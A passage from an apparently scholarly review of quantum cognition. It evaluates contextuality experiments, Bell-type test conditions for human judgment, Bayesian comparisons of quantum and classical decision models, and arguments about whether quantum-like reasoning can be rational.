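Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed Contextuality-by-Default, a theory that allows for signalling. They label answers by context, as described earlier, so "tiger or cat, with growls or whinnies" and "tiger or cat, with snorts or meows" are different variables. They then calculate the most often the two could agree if the same person had an answer to both. With tiger shares of 86% and 23%, at most 23% of people could choose the tiger both times and at most 14% could choose the cat both times, so the answers could agree for at most 37% of people. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to direct influence.

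The same calculation gives a maximum rate of agreement for each of the other three questions. If all four maximums are possible at once, given how people actually paired their answers, direct influence is enough to explain the data. If they aren't, some answers must differ between contexts by more than the shift in their shares requires. Dzhafarov and his colleagues call this extra difference contextuality. For four questions, it is present when

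S − 2 − Δ > 0

where S uses whichever position of the minus sign makes it largest, and Δ adds up how much the average score for each question changes between its two contexts. The tiger's change of 63 points moves the average score by 2 × 0.63 = 1.26, because scores run from −1 to +1. S would therefore have to be above 3.26 even if nothing else had changed. It was 2.42, so "The Animal Acts" shows no contextuality. Neither do the wind directions, where S exceeds 2 by 0.48 and Δ is 0.68.

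In *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) applied this approach to a range of earlier behavioural experiments and to the surveys on question order, and found no good evidence of contextuality in any of them. For two questions asked in both orders, the measure is twice the gap between the two shares of matching answers, minus Δ, and a positive value indicates contextuality. The QQ equality makes that gap zero, so any survey that obeys the equality is free of contextuality. In the Clinton and Gore poll, twice the gap is less than 0.01 and Δ is about 0.30, so the measure is negative. One Pew survey came out slightly positive, at 0.011, but its gap in matching answers was small enough to be sampling error.

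### The Snow Queen and the two-course meal

After these negative results, Dzhafarov and his colleagues suggested that direct influence might explain all dependence on context in human behaviour. Cervantes and Dzhafarov then designed an experiment to find an exception by making the correlations as strong as possible. They recruited 1,799 people online and told them about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. Each person chose one of two characters and one of two descriptions, and had to match them correctly. About 92% did so, with these results:

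| Choices offered | First correct combination | Second correct combination |
|---|---|---|
| Gerda or the Troll; beautiful or unattractive | Gerda, beautiful: 88.7% | Troll, unattractive: 11.3% |
| Gerda or the Troll; kind or evil | Gerda, kind: 84.1% | Troll, evil: 15.9% |
| Snow Queen or Old Finn Woman; beautiful or unattractive | Snow Queen, beautiful: 83.7% | Finn Woman, unattractive: 16.3% |
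| Snow Queen or Old Finn Woman; kind or evil | Snow Queen, evil: 62.6% | Finn Woman, kind: 37.4% |

Among correct answers, S is 4, the largest possible value. The share choosing "kind" shifted most, falling from 84.1% to 37.4% when the characters changed. Together the four shifts give a Δ of 1.55, so the measure of contextuality is 4 − 2 − 1.55 = 0.45. Including the incorrect answers lowers it to 0.28, with a 99.99% confidence interval that only just excludes zero.

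Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, ran six more experiments with 6,192 people. In one, a woman, Alice, was ordering two courses out of a starter, a main course and a dessert. Each course had a high-calorie and a low-calorie option, and she wanted one of each kind. Participants chose for her, and the website didn't let them continue until they had followed her wishes. Three other experiments had the same structure, with clothes, presents or exercises in place of food. All four showed contextuality, with values from 1.22 to 1.55 out of a possible 2. An experiment with directions at forks in a path gave 0.76, and one with coloured shapes gave −0.98, so direct influence was enough to explain that last result.

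### Whether the instructions created the contextuality

In both studies, the rules guaranteed the strong correlations. No fixed set of choices can satisfy all four parts of the Snow Queen task. Someone who prefers Gerda has to choose "beautiful". "Beautiful" goes with the Snow Queen, the Snow Queen goes with "evil", and "evil" goes with the Troll instead of Gerda. Similarly, three courses can't all differ when there are only two calorie levels. Participants never faced this conflict because each saw only one pair of choices.

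Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that the rules did not guarantee a positive result. Moving each share in their table by seven points, in suitable directions, would bring the measure just below zero. About two-thirds of randomly chosen sets of shares would show no contextuality. The experiment with coloured shapes also confirms that this kind of experiment can produce a negative result.

This answers the objection that the result was inevitable, but it also shows what the experiments measured. The rules fixed S, so only the amount each choice shifted when its partner changed could vary. A positive result therefore means that people followed the rules and their preferences didn't shift too much.

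Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, describe an easy way to get the highest score. A participant could choose the first course by tossing a coin and then pick the opposite calorie level for the second. Every option would be chosen half the time in every context, so Δ would be zero and the measure would be 2, even though the first choice directly and completely determined the second. They extend this model to unequal preferences and show that it can reproduce the published results.

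The disagreement is about what counts as direct influence. Under Contextuality-by-Default, only changes in the share of people choosing each option count. Yearsley and Halliwell also count an influence that operates on every trial but leaves the shares unchanged. They compare it to two fair coins that always land the same way up when tossed together, although each still comes up heads half the time.

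Cervantes and Dzhafarov consider hidden influences that happen not to show up in the shares artificial. This objection is fair in physics, where hiding such an influence would take a remarkable coincidence. It is much weaker here because the instructions told participants to make one choice depend on the other.

Basieva and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out ordinary psychology. They describe a classical model in which a person provisionally chooses all three courses and, if two of those choices break the rule, picks one of the permitted combinations at random. The model has seven free parameters and fits the results for meals, clothes, presents and exercises exactly.

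The results don't favour quantum theory either. An S of 4 is far above the quantum maximum of 2√2, so an entangled state with separate questions can't produce the Snow Queen answers. The standard quantum model of a joint choice also can't explain the three-course task. If the projections for every two courses are compatible, all three can be applied together, which gives the three choices an ordinary joint distribution, and no such distribution can make every pair differ.

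### Ambiguous phrases

Researchers have also looked for contextuality in phrases made of two ambiguous words. "Pitcher", for example, can mean a jug or a baseball player, and the word next to it helps determine which. These studies treat each word as a question and its possible meanings as the answers.

*Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* (2024) describes a study that collected probability judgments from people online for 290 phrases, each containing a verb and its subject or object. Every phrase showed signalling. Under Contextuality-by-Default, 13 of them (4.5%) counted as contextual. If the study didn't account for sampling error, some of those 13 could have met the criterion by chance.

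In another experiment with people, which Tull and Ozawa take from work by Bruza and colleagues, participants interpreted "ring pen" after a prompt for each word that favoured one of its meanings. The experiment recorded whether their interpretation of each word followed its prompt. S was 2.60, but for one of the "ring" prompts, the share of participants who followed it fell from 69% to 49% when the prompt for "pen" changed. The four shifts of this kind add up to a Δ of about 1.20, twice the amount by which S exceeds 2.

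*On the Quantum-like Contextuality of Ambiguous Phrases* (2021) takes some of its phrases from earlier psychological experiments, but its word frequencies come from large collections of text. It finds examples of contextuality using Contextuality-by-Default and a second method, which disregards probabilities and tests whether a single assignment of meanings could account for the combinations that are possible. The frequencies show how writers combine words, but they don't show whether a reader's understanding of a phrase was unsettled before anyone asked about it.

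### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Are Human Judgments of Real and Fake Faces Quantum-like Contextual?*, Bruza, Lee and Hoyte (2025) showed 200 people pairs of faces, one real and one generated by AI, and asked which was fake. They arranged the faces in 20 sets of four, so that each face appeared with two different partners, and reported contextuality in nine sets.

That conclusion depends on a calculation error. Because one face in each pair had to be fake, the two answers always differed. With four faces in a ring this causes no conflict, since the first and third can be fake and the second and fourth real, or the other way round. Bruza and colleagues therefore should have set S to 2, but they used 3. With S at 2, the measure is 2 − 2 − Δ, which cannot be positive, so none of the 20 sets shows contextuality.

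Broom and colleagues handle signalling differently, by calculating the largest share of trials that could come from people with fixed answers who ignore the other question. If the data satisfy no-signalling and S is above 2, this share is (4 − S)/2, which is 59% at the quantum limit. Otherwise, it is the smallest of 128 sums of the observed probabilities.

The share therefore can't exceed 100% minus the largest shift. For "The Animal Acts" it is at most 37%, because the percentage choosing the tiger moved by 63 points. For the correct Snow Queen answers it is zero, because every fixed set of choices breaks at least one of the story's rules. The measure shows how much of the data a model with separate answers would leave unexplained, but a low figure isn't evidence for quantum theory, because someone who reads both lists of options before choosing will also produce one.

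### Conditions for a decisive test

Tull and Ozawa set out four conditions that an experiment would have to meet:

1. It is natural to treat the task as two decisions made in parallel, each drawing on its own part of the mental state.
2. The answers satisfy no-signalling.
3. They violate the Bell-CHSH inequality.
4. S stays within the quantum limit of 2√2.

The first three would rule out every classical model in which the two decisions are separate. The fourth would make a quantum model a possible replacement.

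The argument depends on the first condition, which is the hardest to establish. Tull and Ozawa extend their theorem about sequential questions to show that if one decision can affect the state used for the other, a classical model always exists, even when the answers satisfy no-signalling and violate the inequality. To exclude such models, researchers need a good reason to think that the two decisions don't share information. Ideally, they would also find no order effect when they ask the two questions in sequence.

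Tull and Ozawa tentatively suggest two experiments. In one, people would watch a video and answer one question about the sound (either whether it was loud or whether it was far away) and one about the image (either whether it was red or whether it was natural). In the other, they would see two images and answer one question about each, either whether it was red or whether it was natural. If entanglement is the explanation, the two possible questions about the same stimulus should be incompatible, and so show order effects when people answer both.

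These designs need strongly correlated answers without signalling, and it is hard to get both. Unrelated images would make signalling less likely, but the answers would be nearly independent, and independent answers can't violate the inequality. Closely related images would strengthen the correlations but encourage people to compare the two before answering. To reach the quantum limit in the earlier example, answers would have to match 85% of the time for three pairs of questions and 15% for the fourth, while half the participants still answered yes to each question.

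Physicists can place two particles so far apart that no signal could travel between them in time. Yearsley and Halliwell point out that psychology has no equivalent principle, and they suspect that no experiment on human judgment could ever exclude direct influence. Even a failure to detect signalling would need careful interpretation. With 1,000 people for each pair of questions, sampling error alone would shift each share by about two points on average. That would add roughly 0.14 to Δ, compared with the 0.83 by which an entangled state can exceed the classical limit. An experiment of that size could detect a violation near the quantum limit but could easily miss a small one.

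## Whether the models predict with few assumptions, and what they explain

No experiment has yet ruled out every classical rival to a quantum model, so the main argument for quantum cognition is that it explains many findings with few assumptions. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much a model assumes, because two models with the same number can differ greatly in how many results they could fit.

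### How a model comparison penalises flexibility

Bayesian model comparison measures how strongly each model predicted the data before anyone adjusted its parameters. The researcher first states how plausible each parameter value is, which gives a prior distribution. The model's score is the probability it assigns to the data, averaged over all parameter values, with the more plausible ones counting for more:

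P(data given the model) = ∫ P(data given θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters and p(θ) for the prior. The ratio of two models' scores is the Bayes factor.

Suppose ten people answer a yes-no question. A strict model gives each person a 50% chance of saying yes, while a flexible one allows any chance from 0 to 100%, all equally plausible. The flexible model gives each of the 11 possible totals the same probability, 0.09. The strict model gives five yeses a probability of 0.25 and eight yeses a probability of 0.04. Five yeses therefore favour the strict model by 2.7 to 1, even though the flexible model could fit them perfectly. Eight yeses favour the flexible model by about 2 to 1.

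The method's result depends partly on the priors, because a vague prior lowers a model's score. The model with the best score may also be only the least bad of those the researcher thought to include.

### Plans and final choices in gambles

In 2015, Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin used this method on data from Barkan and Busemeyer's *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point* (2003). One hundred people had to play a first gamble, such as an even chance of winning 200 or losing 140. Beforehand, they said whether they would play it again if they won, and whether they would if they lost. After seeing the result, they made a final choice about whether to play again.

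People often departed from their plans, even when the result was the one they had planned for. Standard decision theory rules out this behavior, called dynamic inconsistency, because the plan already took that result into account.

Barkan and Busemeyer explained it with prospect theory. In their model, planners ignore the imagined result, but people who have actually won or lost add the result to what they might win or lose next. Suppose the value of a gain is its square root, and a loss hurts 1.1 times as much as an equal gain pleases. A planner values the second gamble at (14.1 − 13.0)/2 = 0.6, which is more than the 0 from not playing, and so plans to play. After a win of 200, stopping is worth 14.1. Playing again, for a total of 400 or 60, is worth (20 + 7.7)/2 = 13.9, so the winner stops.

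The quantum model uses the same values but starts with a state that has four equal coordinates, for win-play, win-stop, lose-play and lose-stop. Seeing a win sets the two "lose" coordinates to zero. A planner hasn't seen the result, so all four stay nonzero. The routes through winning and losing then interfere, as in the quantum model of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The two models have four parameters each and share three of them: how quickly the value of money levels off, how much more losses hurt than gains please, and the chance that a person simply repeats the plan. The prospect-theory model's fourth parameter is a person's sensitivity to differences in value, and the quantum model's is the strength of interference, γ. The 2015 comparison favoured the quantum model.

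In *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) reanalysed the same choices and added a third model with four parameters, in which people compare the gambles one feature at a time and stop at the first large difference. The quantum model was the best of the three for 82% of participants, against 11% for prospect theory and 7% for the feature-by-feature model. With flat priors, the quantum model's share fell to 74%.

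This is some of the best evidence that a quantum model can predict with few assumptions. The models had the same number of parameters, the method penalised flexibility, and the analysis treated each person separately, which avoids the problems of pooling. But both studies used the same 100 people, so the second is not a replication. Fisher and colleagues also found that all three models underestimated how much inconsistency varied from one gamble to another.

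The quantum model's treatment of planning is questionable too. Participants made one plan for a win and another for a loss, but the model gives both plans the same probability, as if the planner had not been told which result to suppose. The quantum account of the primary elections assumed that supposing a candidate had won a state changed the person's state of mind. If supposing a win did the same here, plans and final choices would have identical probabilities, and the model could no longer explain why they differ.

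A simpler classical model could use the same idea without interference. If γ is zero, the plan is an average of what the person would do after a win and after a loss. This produces inconsistency whenever the two final choices differ, and it describes someone who loses track of which result they are planning for. Earlier work by quantum modellers estimated γ to be well below zero, which counts against this version. Planners might also take the imagined result partly into account, whereas the prospect-theory model assumes they ignore it completely. Fisher and colleagues tested neither alternative.

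### Five patterns in causal reasoning

In *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017) tried to explain several reasoning errors with one set of assumptions. They studied how people reason about two independent causes of one effect, such as exercise and diet as causes of weight loss. Based on three experiments, they argued that their framework explains five patterns in this reasoning, and they knew of no other theory that explained all five.

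A single plane can produce all five. For example, the line for "weight loss" can be at 0 degrees, "more exercise" at 30 and "better diet" at 45, with the state starting 60 degrees from "better diet".

| Pattern | What people do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Treat the chance of A given B as the chance of B given A | Weight loss given exercise is 0.75, and so is exercise given weight loss |
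| Memorylessness | Judge by the latest fact alone | Weight loss is 0.50 after exercise and then diet, the same as after diet alone |
| Order effect | Reach a different judgment if the facts come in the other order | Weight loss is 0.75 after diet and then exercise |
| Violation of the Markov condition | Let news of one independent cause change their estimate of the other | Learning about exercise raises the chance of a better diet from 0.25 to 0.93 |
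| Anti-discounting | Once they know the effect occurred, think one cause makes the other more likely | Given weight loss, learning about exercise raises the chance of a better diet from 0.50 to 0.93 |

The first two patterns follow for any angles, because each new fact puts the state on a single line. The next two follow for almost any angles. Anti-discounting requires angles that put the diet line closer to the exercise line than to the weight-loss line. One assumption therefore accounts for most of the patterns, and the programme needs models that explain this much with so few assumptions.

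The usual classical approach represents causes and effects as a network. When people's judgments violate the network's rules, modellers often add a hidden cause, such as an interest in health that leads people both to exercise and to eat well. Trueblood and colleagues object that researchers tend to add such causes only after the simpler network fails. They also cite a 2014 study by Rehder, who found that people violated the rules just as often with abstract, unnamed variables as with familiar topics. With unnamed variables, people have no background knowledge that could suggest a hidden cause.

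But a much simpler rule, judging by how closely the latest fact goes with the thing in question, also gives all five patterns. If closeness is the same in both directions, reciprocity follows, and ignoring earlier facts gives memorylessness and order effects. The plane adds a constraint that this rule lacks. If the lines for two causes are 30 and 45 degrees from the line for "weight loss", they must be either 15 or 75 degrees apart, so the chance of one cause given the other must be 0.93 or 0.07. If the coordinates are complex numbers, any value between those is also possible, so the constraint is much weaker.

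### Testing incompatibility itself

Trueblood and colleagues compared models with two, four and eight dimensions rather than assuming that everyone reasons in two. In the two-dimensional model, the three events (weight loss, exercise and diet) are all incompatible. The eight-dimensional model has a coordinate for each of the eight combinations of these events, so all three are compatible and the model is fully classical. The four-dimensional model lies between them.

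All the models use the same probability rule and differ in which events a person can consider together. Comparing them therefore tests the assumption of incompatibility more directly than comparing a quantum model with an unrelated classical one. A larger model can fit worse than a smaller one, because the smaller models are not special cases of the larger ones.

Classical representations described the data better as people became familiar with the task. The best representation also varied between people and was related to their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The effect of familiarity fits the earlier suggestion that experience can make questions compatible. However, a classical reasoner who relied on the latest fact at first and learned with practice to combine all the facts would change in much the same way.

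Opinion polls provide similar evidence. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, cite field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as the election approached. Experience with the issues could explain this too, but people may simply have formed firmer opinions, which an earlier question would influence less.

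Wang and Busemeyer admit that researchers can "only speculate" in advance about which questions are compatible. This does no harm if an experiment then tests the speculation. But as with the surveys, a modeller who decides only after seeing the results can explain away any missing order effect by calling the questions compatible.

A Bayesian comparison can measure how much this freedom should count against a model. Three events form three pairs, and each pair can be compatible or not, which gives eight possible arrangements. Suppose that one arrangement gives the data a probability of 0.08 and the other seven give them almost none. A modeller who predicted that arrangement can use the full 0.08. One who had no reason to prefer it should average over all eight, which gives about 0.01. A classical model that gave the data a probability of 0.02 would lose to the first modeller's model by four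 to one but beat the second's by about two to one. The penalty grows quickly with the number of events, since five events form ten pairs and allow 1,024 arrangements.

### The debate of 2013

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Pothos and Busemeyer's 2013 article with commentaries from other researchers. Critics of the programme object that its models are too flexible, give old explanations new names, and don't describe how the mind works.

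In response to the charge that quantum models are too flexible, Pothos and Busemeyer argue that every quantum model must obey the same axioms, which constrain one another as a "team". A theorist who uses separate rules of thumb can change one without affecting the rest. Wang and Busemeyer add that these constraints make quantum models easier to refute than many psychological theories, and give the QQ equality as their main example.

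Some quantum models fail to fit data. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* describes a network that could not produce a rate below 46% for one version of the two-stage gamble, whatever its quantum parameters. The observed rate was 41%. The general interference formula would have allowed 41%, so the limit came from this network's additional assumptions. The axioms rule out little until a modeller fixes the number of dimensions, the starting state and the angles.

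One objection is that quantum models give new names to existing ideas, and that "thinking of the likelier property first" or "being influenced by the last answer" would explain the errors just as well without vectors. Pothos and Busemeyer accept that some quantum models formalise existing ideas, such as query theory, in which people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions whose order matters. They also point to a 2011 study in which a quantum model did better than a matched model based on averaging.

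Putting an idea into mathematics is useful if the mathematics has consequences that the original idea didn't have. The QQ equality was one such consequence, and the constraint on angles in the causal example could be another. The critics are right that a quantum model adds little where it only reproduces a pattern that a rule of thumb already described.

Pothos and Busemeyer say that quantum models, like Bayesian ones, start from what a mind needs to compute and leave the mechanism until later. Bayesian models can also be criticized for leaving out the mechanism. But under standard assumptions, Bayesian reasoning is the correct way to handle uncertainty, which is a reason to expect a mind to use it, while quantum models need a different justification.

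### One framework, many models

The programme's supporters also value its range. Huang and colleagues, several of whom designed the models, start each topic in their 2025 review with the findings that motivated a quantum account and end with criticism of the models. So even researchers who designed the models accept that fitting the findings doesn't settle whether a quantum model is right.

Researchers turned to quantum probability to explain findings that classical models already struggled with, so the findings it explains are not a representative sample of human thought. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* concedes that classical models describe much of cognition well, and says the programme's value depends on finding where those models fail.

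The applications use the same rule for probabilities, but each has its own dimensions, starting state and parameters. Fisher and colleagues note that the gambling model is similar in structure to the quantum models of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the face task. A strict test of generality would be to estimate a person's interference parameter in one of these tasks and use it, unchanged, to predict that person's choices in another.

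### Why a limited mind might use quantum probability

Some theorists justify the basic assumptions by appealing to bounded rationality, the idea that people reason with limited time, memory and attention. They argue that no single finding could justify the assumptions, and that none is needed. They accept that interference terms often add parameters that fit the data without explaining them.

The argument assumes that the mind can take only one perspective at a time. Within a perspective, every question it covers has a yes or no answer, and ordinary logic and probability apply. No single perspective covers all the questions, so the mind has to switch between perspectives. If the perspectives fit together as lines and planes do in quantum theory, Gleason's theorem implies that probabilities must be squared lengths. The squared-length rule would then follow from how the mind is organised.

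This would explain why incompatibility is common in thought and why unfamiliar questions show it most. But the limits alone don't lead to quantum probability. The three-state classical model described earlier is also limited, since it retains only the last answer, and it violates the QQ equality. The crucial assumption is that perspectives fit together like lines and planes, and it needs its own evidence. Gleason's theorem also requires at least three dimensions, so it doesn't support the two-dimensional models that make the boldest predictions.

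### Quantum-like states from ordinary neurons

If quantum-like states describe thought, a classical brain must be able to produce them. Khrennikov and Yamada (2025), in *Quantum-like representation of neuronal networks' activity*, try to show how it could. They model networks of neurons whose activity rises and falls in waves, using a mathematical theory in which the fluctuations of classical waves determine a density matrix, the kind of state used in open-system models.

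Suppose two networks produce signals with average power 3 and 1, and the average product of the signals is 1. Dividing by the total power, 4, gives a matrix with 0.75 and 0.25 on the diagonal and 0.25 in the other two places. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of two answers. Adding the signals and dividing by √2 corresponds to a question whose line is halfway between the first two. The combined signal has power (3 + 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 3, so the probability is 3/4. Without the correlation, it would have been 1/2. The extra 1/4 is an interference term that comes entirely from ordinary waves.

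The example helps explain how a classical system could follow the squared-length rule. It doesn't explain how a share of power becomes a single answer, or why giving that answer would put the networks into the state that projection requires. Those two steps distinguish quantum cognition from a description of correlated signals.

Khrennikov and Yamada describe their work as purely theoretical and propose tests that use recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. They say experiments are still far from detecting entangled states of neural networks. They attribute any such entanglement to electromagnetic signals, which connect any two points in the brain almost immediately. These signals are a problem for a Bell test with people, which requires two decisions that don't share information.

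*Multi-Dimensional Quantum-like Resources from Complex Synchronized Networks*, also from 2025, constructs quantum-like states from synchronised classical networks and suggests models of cognition as a possible future use. Such work shows that quantum cognition is compatible with a classical brain, but it is not evidence that brains use these states.

### Whether quantum reasoning can be rational

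In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) describe reconciling Bayesian standards with people's apparent fallacies as one of the most important challenges in decision theory. The classic argument for those standards is that anyone whose probabilities break the classical rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss.

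The two-dimensional Linda model gives "feminist bank teller" a probability of 0.093 and "bank teller" 0.024. Someone with these beliefs should be willing to pay $9.30 for a ticket worth $100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and to sell for $2.40 a ticket worth $100 if she is a bank teller. After both trades, they lose at least $6.90 whatever is true of Linda. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays, and if she is a feminist bank teller, the two payments cancel, so in both cases they lose $6.90. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they owe another $100.

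A defender of quantum reasoning can reply that a Dutch book needs bets that can be settled together. For compatible questions, quantum probabilities follow the classical rules, so no Dutch book is possible. For incompatible questions, "yes to B" and "yes to A, then yes to B" describe different procedures, and nobody can carry out both on the same state. This is a good reply when the bets are about what a person will say, since asking A may change the answer to B. It fails for Linda, because whether she is a bank teller doesn't depend on what anyone has been thinking about.

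*Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (2017) considers someone choosing between lotteries whose outcomes depend on quantum-like measurements. It requires that the person's preferences stay consistent as results come in, and derives the projection rule from this requirement. Most of the classical axioms of rational choice still hold. Projection is therefore a sensible way to update beliefs about something that behaves like a quantum system, but the proof doesn't show that it is sensible for beliefs about Linda or about a gamble decided by chance.

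More modestly, Trueblood and colleagues present quantum cognition as a theory of how people do reason, not how they should. A person with limited memory might still benefit from a simple representation if the effort it saves outweighs the errors it causes. To support that claim, researchers would have to measure the effort saved and the errors, and compare them with those of a classical shortcut that requires as little memory.
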